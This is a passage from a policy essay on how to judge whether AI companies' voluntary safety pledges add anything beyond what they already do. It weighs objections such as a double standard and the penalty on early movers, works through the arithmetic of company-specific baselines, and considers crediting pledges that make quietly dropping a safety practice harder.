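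But Salzman and Weisbach don't recommend ignoring additionality for offsets. Almost any forest or farm could claim to store carbon, so without a test, empty credits would swamp the market. AI pledges come from a handful of companies, so there would be fewer empty ones. Still, many of the 2023 and 2026 promises described things the leading developers were already doing. The sensible reply to the charge of a double standard is to match the test to the reward. A pledge that earns only praise can be judged as leniently as a tax credit, while one that replaces a law should have to meet the standard for offsets.

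Another objection is that the standard penalises early movers. A strict test of the Seoul promise, for example, gives credit only to latecomers and none to the three companies that had already published safety frameworks. A baseline based on each company's own past can even discourage improvement, because improving now raises the baseline later. Critics made this complaint about an American tax credit that paid 25 percent of a company's research spending above its own baseline.

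Suppose an assessor credits a developer only for safety tests above its average for the previous three years. If the developer runs 30 extra tests this year, it gets credit for all 30, but its baseline rises by 10 in each of the next three years. As long as it stays above the baseline, it loses credit for 30 tests over those years, which cancels the original gain.

The assessor can fix this by setting the baseline on one date and keeping it for a few years, though more free riders will get credit as practices improve. It can also publish two results, one for how much a company does and one for how much its pledge changed. Anthropic might then score well on the first and poorly on the second without anyone concluding that its safeguards don't matter.

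Finally, a pledge can be useful because it helps keep an existing practice in place. Any company could claim that it might otherwise have stopped, so an assessor could give credit only if the pledge makes stopping harder in a way that outsiders can check, for example by requiring six months' notice or by letting the auditor announce that it has lost access. Britain could make a similar promise in Manchester to keep its AI Security Institute open and let it publish its findings. The promise would change nothing in 2027, but it could matter if a later government wanted to close the institute.
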